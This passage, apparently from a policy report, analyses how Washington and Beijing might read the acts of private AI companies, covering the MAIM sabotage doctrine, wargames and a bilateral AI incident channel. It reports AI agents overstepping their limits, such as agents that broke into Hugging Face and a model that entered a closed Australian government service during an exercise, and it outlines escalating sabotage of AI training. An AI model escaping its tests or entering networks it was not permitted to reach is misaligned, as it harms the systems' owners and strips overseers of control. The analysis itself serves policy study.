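Xiao's finding also does not establish that Beijing would blame Washington for a company's act. A researcher can treat DeepMind as a measure of what American technology can do without believing that the president chose its projects. This may be sensible for a military planner, since the Pentagon can buy what American companies make. It would be more dangerous for the planner to assume that the White House had ordered a company's launch, and Xiao's evidence bears only indirectly on how often that happens.

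### The control dilemma

Both governments face a trade-off because of these beliefs. Tighter control over a company makes a government's assurances about it more credible, but also makes the rival government more likely to treat the company's acts as state policy.

A simple formula shows when more control helps. This is a simplification, like the earlier formula for a rival's decision to act. Suppose a company has alarmed a rival government, which wants to know how likely further harm is. Let c be the share of the company's conduct that its government controls, from 0 to 1. Let s be the chance that the government would use that control against the rival, and q the chance that the company would cause harm if left to itself. The danger is then

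c × s + (1 − c) × q

Suppose a rival's fear of the other government, s, is 0.2 and its fear of an unsupervised company, q, is 0.4. Raising the government's control over the company, c, from 0.3 to 0.9 then lowers the danger from 0.34 to 0.22. If the rival distrusts the other government and puts s at 0.7, the same increase in control raises the danger from 0.49 to 0.67. Control is reassuring only when s is smaller than q. Friendly governments can therefore reassure each other by supervising their companies more closely, but Washington and Beijing may alarm each other by doing so, particularly during a dispute over Taiwan.

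The formula treats all control alike, but a government may be able to stop a company without being able to command it. A rival has little to fear from a government that can halt a dangerous test but cannot order an attack. In 2026 the United States was closer to this position than either side's rhetoric suggests. Washington switched off Anthropic's models in an evening but failed over several months to make the company change its terms. Beijing still has little reason to find this comforting, because Washington used its power to stop Anthropic mainly to keep the models away from foreigners, and the Pentagon had other suppliers that accepted its terms.

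The rival may also misjudge how much control the government has. Patell and Guest warn that foreign governments might believe Washington has close links with American AI companies even if the links are weak. This is worse than either strong control or weak control that the rival recognizes, because the rival blames the government for everything the company does while the government cannot prevent it. Events in the summer of 2026 made this mistake easier. After Lutnick's letter, a Chinese official could assume that Washington had chosen not to stop any American model still on the market. A month later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and for several days the American government did not know whose they were.

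Governments also have an incentive to keep their relationship with companies vague, because they can then take credit for a company's success and disown its mistakes. China could do this with the civilian vessels that harassed the USNS *Impeccable* in 2009. A rival that expects this will doubt a denial even when it is true.

The dilemma would be especially sharp for Beijing if a Chinese open-weight model helped someone attack an American power grid. Beijing could truthfully say that it had not chosen to release the model and could not recall it. Few people in Washington who had read the House report would believe that Beijing had not chosen the release, and hearing that the model could not be recalled would give them no reason to feel safer. If Beijing then took control of all future releases to prevent another attack, it would confirm the report's claim that Chinese developers answer to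 the state.

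## Would a government use sabotage or force over a company's breakthrough?

A government that distrusts its rival's assurances about a company can try to stop the company's work. Its spies could secretly sabotage the work, its hackers could shut down the company's computers, and as a last resort its missiles could destroy them. Some American strategists expect rivals to do this, and they think the threat of such attacks could help keep the peace.

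### The argument for mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, presents the best-known version of this idea. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. Schmidt used to lead Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers.

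Their argument starts from what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence. It might develop new weapons fast enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to leave them alone, which is an extreme form of the commitment problem, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of its AI. The rivals would therefore disable any project that seemed close to success. A state that understands this should expect to lose such a project, so it has less reason to start one.

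The measures form a ladder, from the mildest to the most dangerous:

- espionage, to learn what a project is doing and where
- covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training so that the model turns out worse
- open cyberattacks, for example on a data center's cooling system or the power plants that supply it
- physical attacks on data centers
- wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI

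Hendrycks and his coauthors thought physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They compared covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 and that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel.

All this assumes that a rival can find out what a project is doing. In a later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) called security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax" and said that the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily.

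The scheme also needs red lines that a government warns its rival not to cross. The main one is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and build their successors. Human researchers who use AI to help with their work would not cross it.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, in which each side threatens to retaliate after an attack. But under MAIM, a state strikes before its rival has succeeded, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear program. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to prevent a destabilizing project for some years, while governments work out how to verify what each other's developers are doing.

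### Threatening a government to stop a company

Hendrycks and Khoja write mainly about states, but much of their evidence that the danger is near comes from companies. They quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on how AI could speed up AI research, and argue that states cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. A rival state would therefore threaten Washington or Beijing, while a company decided whether to continue the work.

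A threat of sabotage or force would affect the company only if its government took the threat seriously, knew that the company was doing the forbidden research, and stopped it in time. Washington has shown that it can stop a company quickly. In June 2026 a letter from the commerce secretary led Anthropic to switch off two models within hours. But those models were already on sale, and both governments know much less about the companies' internal research than about their products.

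A company may also have less reason than its government to fear an attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary published by the research organization RAND, objected that stopping a project costs a developer about as much as having it destroyed. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let V be what the developer gains by finishing, p the chance that a rival wrecks the project first, and E any further loss from the attack. A developer that stops gets nothing. One that continues can expect

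(1 − p) × V − p × E

If E is zero, continuing is worthwhile at any p below 1. If V is 100 and p is 0.8, continuing is worthwhile unless E is more than 25.

E could be enormous for a government because it includes the risk of a war, but for a company it is mostly the cost of buildings and chips, which its government might help to replace. The same threat could therefore frighten a president but not deter a chief executive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined developer would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. That would slow a company down, but one that expects to lead a vast new market might accept the expense.

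Competition weakens the threat further. If Anthropic abandoned a project under Chinese pressure, OpenAI and Google might continue theirs, leaving Beijing no safer. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He favors arms control between the superpowers, partly because it would ease the pressure on the companies. Sabotaging the leading company would increase the pressure on the companies just behind it, since each would see a chance to take first place.

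A rival state could threaten the company directly instead of its government. In June 2014 North Korea described *The Interview*, a Sony Pictures comedy about a plot to kill its leader, as an act of war. In November hackers wiped thousands of the studio's computers and published its private emails. After threats against movie theaters, Sony canceled the planned release, although it later showed the film online and in some theaters. The FBI blamed North Korea less than four weeks after the attack. President Obama called the attack vandalism rather than an act of war, imposed modest sanctions and said he wished Sony had spoken to him before canceling the release.

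North Korea got part of what it wanted from a private company without causing a military confrontation. But the film was a comedy that did not affect the balance of power, so Obama had little reason to take large risks over it. He might have responded very differently if the hackers had destroyed a system that the Pentagon was counting on.

### Is a data center a lawful target?

In peacetime, it would generally be illegal for a state to use force against another country over a company's AI breakthrough, because international law allows force only in self-defense or with the authorization of the United Nations Security Council. Many governments accept that a state may also strike first when an attack is imminent, but training an AI model is not an attack, and the possibility that someone might later misuse the model does not make an attack imminent. In June 1981, Israel bombed the Osirak reactor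 in Iraq, saying that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the raid.

Hendrycks and Khoja want the rules on force to change. They argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, that threatening to sabotage it is self-defense, and that norms will adapt once officials understand the stakes. Norms on force have changed before, but for now a government that bombed a private laboratory would have little legal support. Covert sabotage may fall short of a use of force but could still violate the other state's sovereignty. The saboteur could not justify it as a countermeasure, because building a powerful model breaks no obligation to a foreign state.

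Different rules apply once a war has begun. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker may target an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. China has joined the protocol, and the United States accepts much the same test although it has not joined. A data center that ran Claude for the Pentagon's operations would probably qualify as a target, even if hospitals and schools used the same building. The attacker would then have to judge whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive. Lawyers disagree about how to count the loss of a digital service when nobody is hurt and nothing else is damaged.

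Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building the largest data centers far from cities and using inspections to distinguish threatening projects from centers that only serve consumers. Both steps would protect civilians. But a remote site with few staff could be a more tempting target, because an attacker could destroy it and hope for a limited response. Inspectors would also have to know what a center was doing at the time, since many companies use the same kinds of chips to train new models and to answer customers.

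Protecting the companies also has risks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival that wanted to stop them could threaten them only with missiles. Better computer security at OpenAI or DeepSeek would remove a rival's options short of military force. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly advise against protective measures that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. But companies need strong security against thieves and criminals anyway, so it would be hard to ask one to leave its systems open for the sake of strategic stability.

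### Could a press release cross a red line?

Suppose an American company announced that its AI had designed the next model without human researchers. Taken literally, the announcement would describe an intelligence recursion. But the marketing department might have meant that AI wrote the code while people chose the experiments, which is still assisted research. A Chinese analyst would have to decide which was true without being able to inspect the laboratory.

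The announcement would only be evidence of forbidden activity that had taken place weeks or months before. A government that attacked in response might destroy a data center after the company had copied the finished model elsewhere. A more discreet company could run the same research and announce nothing, so a policy of acting on announcements would punish companies more for disclosing their research than for doing it.

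The RAND critics consider this uncertainty the scheme's worst fault. Michael Mazarr, one of the three, restated their case in early 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He wrote that each side would study the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, adds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, may not arrive as a single observable event.

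Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments can clarify their warnings through continuing talks, and if those fail, a mild act of sabotage can show that a line has been crossed.

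The comparison with the power grid only partly applies to companies. A vague threat deters people who know about it and want to stay well clear of anything that might trigger it. Foreign intelligence chiefs know that attacking the grid would be a grave step, but a company that publishes a boast to win customers may not realize that anyone could see it as a provocation.

Mild sabotage is also a poor way to warn a company. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so engineers might blame a faulty chip or a bug and start again. If they did find an intruder, they would have to work out whether it was a foreign state, a criminal or a competitor. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who was responsible. That may be true of the general risk, but a particular warning only works if the company knows who sent it.

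A government could also make the reverse mistake and take a break-in by a company's AI agents for sabotage by another state. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had entered a Chinese laboratory instead, they would have copied files and run their own code on its servers. Investigators who expected American sabotage would have found something closely resembling the first two steps of the ladder.

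### How much time would sabotage buy?

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubt that either country could carry out the larger threats. In Mazarr's summary, neither could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also notes that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack, so the threat of attack gives states a reason to hurry.

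An attacker that wanted only to delay one project might not need to hit hundreds of targets. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. But the leading companies keep copies of their models, can rent computers elsewhere and have competitors close behind. To delay American AI as a whole, Beijing would have to attack several companies at about the same time, which would look much more like a war.

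Past sabotage has had mixed results. After the Osirak raid, Iraq pursued a larger and more secret program to enrich uranium, which went largely undetected until after the 1991 Gulf War. Stuxnet disabled roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them within months. Both targets were government programs with scarce equipment, which should have been easier to set back than software that engineers can copy. But AI training also depends on scarce chips, and replacing a large data center would take much longer than restoring a file.

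David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, also raises an objection about timing. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, so a rival would notice it too late. They reply that most projections run from months to years, and that governments could agree on an earlier red line if the recursion turned out to be too fast. An earlier line would be safer, but it would also forbid work that companies already regard as routine.

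Like the RAND critics, Abecassis also argues that sabotage would do too little damage to deter a determined rival. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even if deterrence failed, because a rival that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions, and others could then justify stronger measures. Their argument is reasonable when a government is behind the project. But if a company ignored the warnings or never received them, its continued work would reveal little about its government's intentions.

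The two authors respond that the dangers their critics describe come mostly from the race for superintelligence itself. They argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments with or without a doctrine. They concede that a country with weak AI of its own, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. Although the fear would exist anyway, as they say, a doctrine affects what officials prepare for. A cyber command that has already placed its tools inside a company's network can act on a false alarm much faster than one that has not.

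Two recent game-theory studies reach opposite conclusions about whether restraint would be rational. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth but both sides choose sabotage. Martin and Kelly's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.

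Whether governments sabotage each other's AI companies depends on the payoffs, as a small example shows. Suppose each government gets 4 if both leave the other's companies alone and 2 if both sabotage them. A government that sabotages alone gets 5, and its victim gets 1. Whatever the other does, each government does better by sabotaging, so both end up with 2. Now suppose retaliation cuts the lone saboteur's payoff from 5 to 3. Each government then does better by holding back if it expects the other to hold back, but it still does better by sabotaging if it expects sabotage. Both could therefore stay at 4 if they trusted each other, but would still end up at 2 if they didn't.

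In RAND's model, adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes each reduced stability. The result for repeated rounds is a little surprising, because players who meet again can usually punish betrayal and reward cooperation. The model has only two players, both states. If a company continued its research while its government cooperated, it would look to the other state as if the government had cheated.

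Other RAND researchers would rather make attacks pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, drawing on how the superpowers stabilized their nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's version adds formal promises not to attack the other side's AI. He points out that the Cold War was stable because each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas MAIM relies on first strikes. Private companies would have to do much of the necessary work, such as spreading computers across more sites, and they would want funding for it.

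### What players do in simulations

No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a frontier AI company over a breakthrough, so researchers have used games to study the question. In RAND's "Day After AGI" series, players act as senior American officials facing a sudden AI crisis. A simulated national security adviser leads each session, which lasts about two hours. According to Rich Girven of RAND, the team ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and logging more than 1,400 player hours.

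*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers one of the scenarios. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response than those who did not. The players received the same scenario, so the difference came from their existing beliefs about the technology.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a more theoretical study by Burdette and Demelash, is consistent with this. It sets out the variables that make a preventive war more or less likely. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, concluded from this research in his newsletter, Import AI, that if leaders are more likely to attack when they believe in very powerful AI, explaining it to them could make the world more dangerous. He still seemed to find it hard to defend keeping them uninformed. Anthropic faces the same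 problem whenever it briefs officials on what its models may soon be able to do.

An older game, Intelligence Rising, gives companies a larger role. Separate teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, and make decisions about research and policy as AI improves over several simulated years. The facilitators reviewed 43 games played over four years and found that cyber operations were common, mostly for espionage. Cooperation was difficult, and governments kept struggling with the effects of the last generation of AI while companies built the next one. Several teams often reached extremely powerful AI in the same game.

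The first of these results suggests that the bottom of the ladder is easy to reach, and the last counts against the idea that one leader will pull away from everyone else. But the designers decided how fast AI could advance and what hacking could achieve, so players were partly responding to the rules. The findings also rest on what facilitators noticed and remembered.

Games in general are limited as evidence about war because players know that nobody will die, and a two-hour session rewards action over waiting. Many players also work on AI or security and already take the possibility of superintelligence seriously, which heads of government may not. Girven says the purpose of RAND's series is preparedness, not prediction. The games are better at showing which beliefs make people aggressive than at showing how often real leaders would hold those beliefs.

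### The case that no breakthrough would justify force

Sceptics have a strong argument from history. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, and they sounded out Moscow about acting together. President Johnson decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The danger was far clearer than any that AI has yet posed. China also could not have retaliated against the American homeland at the time, whereas the two countries can now destroy each other's cities.

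The sceptics also doubt that any company will produce a decisive breakthrough. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach different fields at different times. Even with a brilliant model, laboratories would need time to test its discoveries and factories would need time to build its designs. If so, a rival would not face a single moment when it had to act or accept defeat.

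Chinese policy gives some support to this view. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* explains that Beijing's priorities and the constraints on Chinese industry have pushed developers toward other kinds of progress. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that the real contest is a long effort to spread AI through the economy, not a short race to AGI. A government that thinks this way has less reason to bomb the first company to reach AGI. Mazarr likewise found that most reports on official Chinese thinking did not describe an approaching moment of strategic defeat.

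Later in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, China's security minister publicly described American models as a danger to critical infrastructure. But he was worried about hacking, which a country can defend against, and he did not write that the United States was about to become unbeatable. Mazarr had predicted that the following months would bring separate, serious incidents rather than a sudden shift of power, and the Hugging Face breach fits that forecast well.

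The speed of imitation also supports the sceptics. A Chinese open-weight model roughly matched the Mythos preview at building exploits within about five months. A Chinese leader who had ordered sabotage against Anthropic in April would have taken a grave risk to prevent a lead that Chinese engineers soon closed, at least in that skill.

Other evidence counts against the sceptics. Leading companies now release major models far more often than in 2023, so the small steps come much closer together. The companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell, so comparisons between products may understate the lead.

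A short lead is also less reassuring if AI begins to speed up its own development. Suppose a Chinese company is eight months behind an American one when the American company reaches the point where AI makes its research three times as fast. The Chinese company needs another eight months to reach that point, and in that time the American company makes as much progress as it used to make in 24 months. The Chinese company would still be eight months behind, but the difference in what the two companies' models could do would have tripled.

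Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this possibility when they dismiss the small gap between the two countries today. Their argument holds only if the speedup is large and lasting and the follower can't steal the leader's methods or weights. The best evidence about the speedup is in the companies' internal records of how much of their research AI already does and how much faster the research goes as a result. A rival government would have to steal those records or rely on what the companies say.

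## Can channels between governments work when the companies are outside them?

Governments that cannot monitor each other's AI companies can at least ask each other what has happened. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up the AI incident channel for this purpose. It will connect the two governments, but most of the incidents that call for it will begin inside companies.

### What the two governments agreed

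On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's top economic official, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that Bessent did not explain how this would work. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal. This probably made it easier for Beijing to accept.

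Trump and Xi endorsed the channel later that week. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the State Council, China's cabinet, published the Chinese text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the few sentences about AI in each. In the American version, the countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." SI stands for "super intelligence," the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still calls the technology AI.

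Both texts also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The next exchange would take place "by November" according to Washington and "in November" according to Beijing. The two governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If a company's AI agent got into a military network, officials would first have to decide which of the two arrangements applied.

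Bessent gave more detail in a speech on November 10. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he described a direct channel through which either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models." He also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems."

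A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. The 1971 nuclear accident agreement was more precise, since it named the events that each side had to report and required both to use the hotline for urgent messages.

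Another difficulty is that "its models" is ambiguous. A closed American model runs on computers that an American company controls, so Washington can reasonably speak for it. But if a criminal in a third country uses a copy of Kimi K3 to attack a hospital in Ohio, it is unclear whether Beijing should send the warning, or how it would know there was anything to warn about.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety but gave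 no details that would help an official decide when to send an alert. At the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

As far as is publicly known, the Shenzhen meeting settled none of the questions about staffing, thresholds or follow-up. It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place as a separate meeting. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

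### The path of one warning

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes and enters the network of a Chinese electricity company. For a warning to help, the AI company must notice what has happened, understand it and tell its government. The government must then decide to warn Beijing, and Beijing must receive the warning and believe it.

Noticing an incident can take longer than the rest of the response. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI noticed its agents' unusual behavior about eight days after the first intrusion and took another day to connect it to Hugging Face. The developer of an open-weight model may never notice, because the model runs on other people's computers. If somebody used a DeepSeek model to attack an American power grid, DeepSeek would probably learn of it from the news.

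A company that notices a problem still has to find out what its agent did and whom it affected. A network address may belong to a hosting firm with thousands of customers, so engineers might see that the agent had reached a server in Guangdong without realizing that the server helped run a power grid. They also have to establish what the agent did not do. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics that were closed to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records linked to individual patients, according to EconoTimes. A foreign government would want such an assurance within the first hour, but a company that gives it before checking may have to retract it.

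The third step depends on managers and lawyers, who may hesitate to report early because the report could be wrong and people who later sue the company could use it. No US federal law requires an early report. The company would also have to choose which agency to call, since the FBI investigates intrusions, CISA defends networks, CAISI tests models and the Treasury negotiated the channel. Chinese companies have clearer reasons to report to the state, which has punished firms for withholding information. But fear of punishment can also lead a manager to hide an accident and hope to fix it before Beijing finds out.

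Officials in Washington might then have their own reasons to hesitate to warn Beijing. A useful warning may have to describe the software flaw that the agent exploited, which American companies may not yet have fixed in their own systems. The warning would also prove that Washington knew of the attack, which would strengthen any later claim that the United States had failed in its duty to stop it. If the two countries were already in a standoff over Taiwan, some officials would probably argue for leaving Beijing confused.

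The last step takes place in the rival capital, where the person who answers must recognize the message as urgent and get it to the officials deciding how to respond. Those officials must also find it credible.

If each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance of working, and they are independent, the whole path works about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). If the two governments build a perfect channel, so that the last two steps never fail, the chance rises only to about 51 percent, because the company's three steps are as unreliable as before. In reality the steps are related, since a company that monitors its agents well is probably also quicker to report. Beijing might also learn the facts some other way, such as from a statement on the company's website.

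### How a day compares with the legal deadlines

Suppose the agent enters the electricity company's network at midnight on Monday. Chinese engineers discover it at 6 a.m., part of a city loses power at noon, and senior leaders meet at 6 p.m. to decide what to do.

Suppose also that the American company is unusually quick. It notices the problem at 4 a.m., understands it by 10 a.m. and calls Washington at noon. American officials take six hours to agree on a message and one hour to deliver it. Beijing receives the warning at 7 p.m., an hour after its leaders began meeting, and needs another six hours to check it against what its own engineers have found, which brings the total to 25 hours.

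The table compares this with slower cases, which are based on the nine days from the Hugging Face breach and the same 13 hours for the two governments.

| Case | Company understands | American officials learn of it | Beijing has checked the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick company | 10 hours | 12 hours | 25 hours |
| Hugging Face pace, report within a day | 9 days | 10 days | About 10½ days |
| Hugging Face pace, New York's limit | 9 days | 12 days | About 12½ days |
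| Hugging Face pace, California's limit | 9 days | 24 days | About 24½ days |

The two limits in the table come from state laws. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. The table is based on the assumptions that both reporting periods start when the company understands what happened and that the laws cover the incident. Whether they would cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face is uncertain.

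Legislators wrote these deadlines so that regulators could learn from accidents. Two weeks is reasonable for that purpose but far too long for a crisis. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, from the morning Kennedy learned of the missiles to Khrushchev's broadcast. The reports also go to state agencies, which have no role in the channel with Beijing and would have to pass the news to Washington first.

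A company may report sooner than the law requires. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach one day after it made the connection, and it reportedly briefed the Trump administration before the announcement. Most of the delay came from OpenAI not knowing about the connection earlier.

In an AI incident, the longest delay comes before either government has anything to send, and sending the message adds very little time. If new equipment cut delivery from an hour to thirty minutes, the quick company's warning would arrive about 3 percent sooner. By contrast, a letter between Washington and Moscow could take many hours in 1962, so the telegraph link that opened in 1963 removed a large part of the delay.

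### Three calls that China did not take

The United States and China's experience with direct lines is not encouraging. On the night of May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav military supply agency but picked the wrong building. A hotline had connected the two presidents since the previous year, but Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton until May 14, after crowds had been throwing stones at the American embassy in Beijing for days.

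The explanation did not help much when it came. An American envoy went to Beijing in June to describe how the mistake had happened, but the Chinese government said it was not convinced. Many Chinese people could not believe that the world's most advanced air force had used the wrong address. The United States later paid compensation, and the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others.

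On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan Island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach officials who could tell them about the 24 crew members. China held the crew for eleven days, until Washington sent a letter that expressed regret without accepting blame. Some analysts think Chinese officers gave their leaders a misleading account of the collision. If so, a call on the first day might not have settled what happened, because China's leaders would have been relying on that account.

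In the third case, a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in early 2023. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on February 4, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, later saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. The two countries' defense ministers did not hold a substantive conversation until April 2024.

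The balloon is the closest of the three to an incident involving a company, because the Chinese government described it as a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that the wind had blown off course. American officials did not believe this. Within a week they had restricted exports to six Chinese organizations that they linked to a military balloon program. But that June, President Biden said he thought Xi had not known where the balloon was. A leader can therefore believe that his rival did not choose an incident and still treat it as an act of the rival's state.

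None of these episodes led to fighting, so an unanswered call does not always lead to disaster. China's leaders may have wanted to agree among themselves before anyone spoke, and silence may have kept an angry official from saying something irreversible. But a bombed embassy and a captured plane stay where they are while leaders deliberate. A week of silence could do much more harm if an AI agent were still moving through a power grid.

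In all three cases, Washington was calling Beijing. If an American company's AI agent were loose in China, Beijing might well make the call. An American official would probably answer, but might know less about the attack than the caller did.

### A notice that stopped at the foreign ministry

A government can also receive a warning in time but fail to get it to the people who need it. On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks in advance. The Russian foreign ministry received the notice, but nobody passed it to the early-warning radar crews.

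The Norwegian rocket was larger than the ones Norway usually launched. It appeared where Russian radar crews expected to see a missile from an American submarine, which could be the first shot in a surprise attack. The crews reported it up the chain of command, and officers activated the briefcase that lets Russia's president authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Within minutes, radar data showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching anything, since relations with Washington were good and Yeltsin had no reason to expect an attack.

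The same failure could easily happen with AI. A Treasury secretary and a vice premier in charge of the economy negotiated the incident channel. If their staffs also run it, a warning about an escaped AI agent will reach people who deal with tariffs. The people who would have to act on the warning work for the Ministry of State Security, the armed forces and the electricity company, and they may not know about it.

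In 1995 the radar crews could also correct the mistake themselves, because they could tell from the rocket's path where it was going. A defender who sees an AI agent copy passwords can't tell from its path through the network so far whether it will stop there or shut down a power station next, so an explanation from outside matters more than it did then.

### What a message can and cannot do

A channel is most useful for correcting factual errors. If an American official tells Beijing which accounts and network addresses an escaped agent is using, Chinese engineers can block them. If that stops the intrusion, Beijing will have confirmed part of the message and will have some reason to believe the rest.

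Denying intent is harder, because a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too, but timing makes a large difference. Suppose Chinese officials initially think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. They also think Washington would warn them before they noticed anything in 60 percent of accidents but only 5 percent of attacks, since a warning would spoil an attack. If such a warning comes, the chance that the intrusion was an accident rises from 50 to about 92 percent (0.30 divided by 0.325).

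If Chinese engineers discovered the intrusion first and Beijing demanded an explanation, Washington would always say it was an accident if it was one, and would say so perhaps 95 percent of the time if it had attacked. Hearing the same claim at this point should therefore raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident only to about 51 percent. An early warning is persuasive because a guilty government would rarely send one, but Washington can send one only if the company notices the intrusion quickly.

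A government could also attack a rival and use the channel to blame a company's runaway agent. If the rival caught the lie, it would doubt every later notice, including the true ones.

A leader can't guarantee to another government how a private company will behave. When Kennedy assured Khrushchev in 1962 that he would take precautions against another stray flight, he was making a promise about his own air force. An American president could promise to have a particular agent shut down, and the order that took Anthropic's models offline in June suggests he could keep his word. But he could not promise that the company's next test would go better, or that its competitors, whose tests his officials may not know about, would have no accidents.

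The channel also seems to leave out the events that have alarmed governments most often so far. Bessent spoke of serious incidents, which would not ordinarily include a product launch or a boast about a new capability. China complained that Mythos existed and that Chinese users could not have it. A call from Washington confirming both facts would not have made Beijing any happier. In the earlier formula for a rival's decision, a message can lower r, the belief that a decisive capability is real, if the company has exaggerated. It does much less to raise h, the belief that somebody will hold the company to harmless use.

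### Does a channel need trust first?

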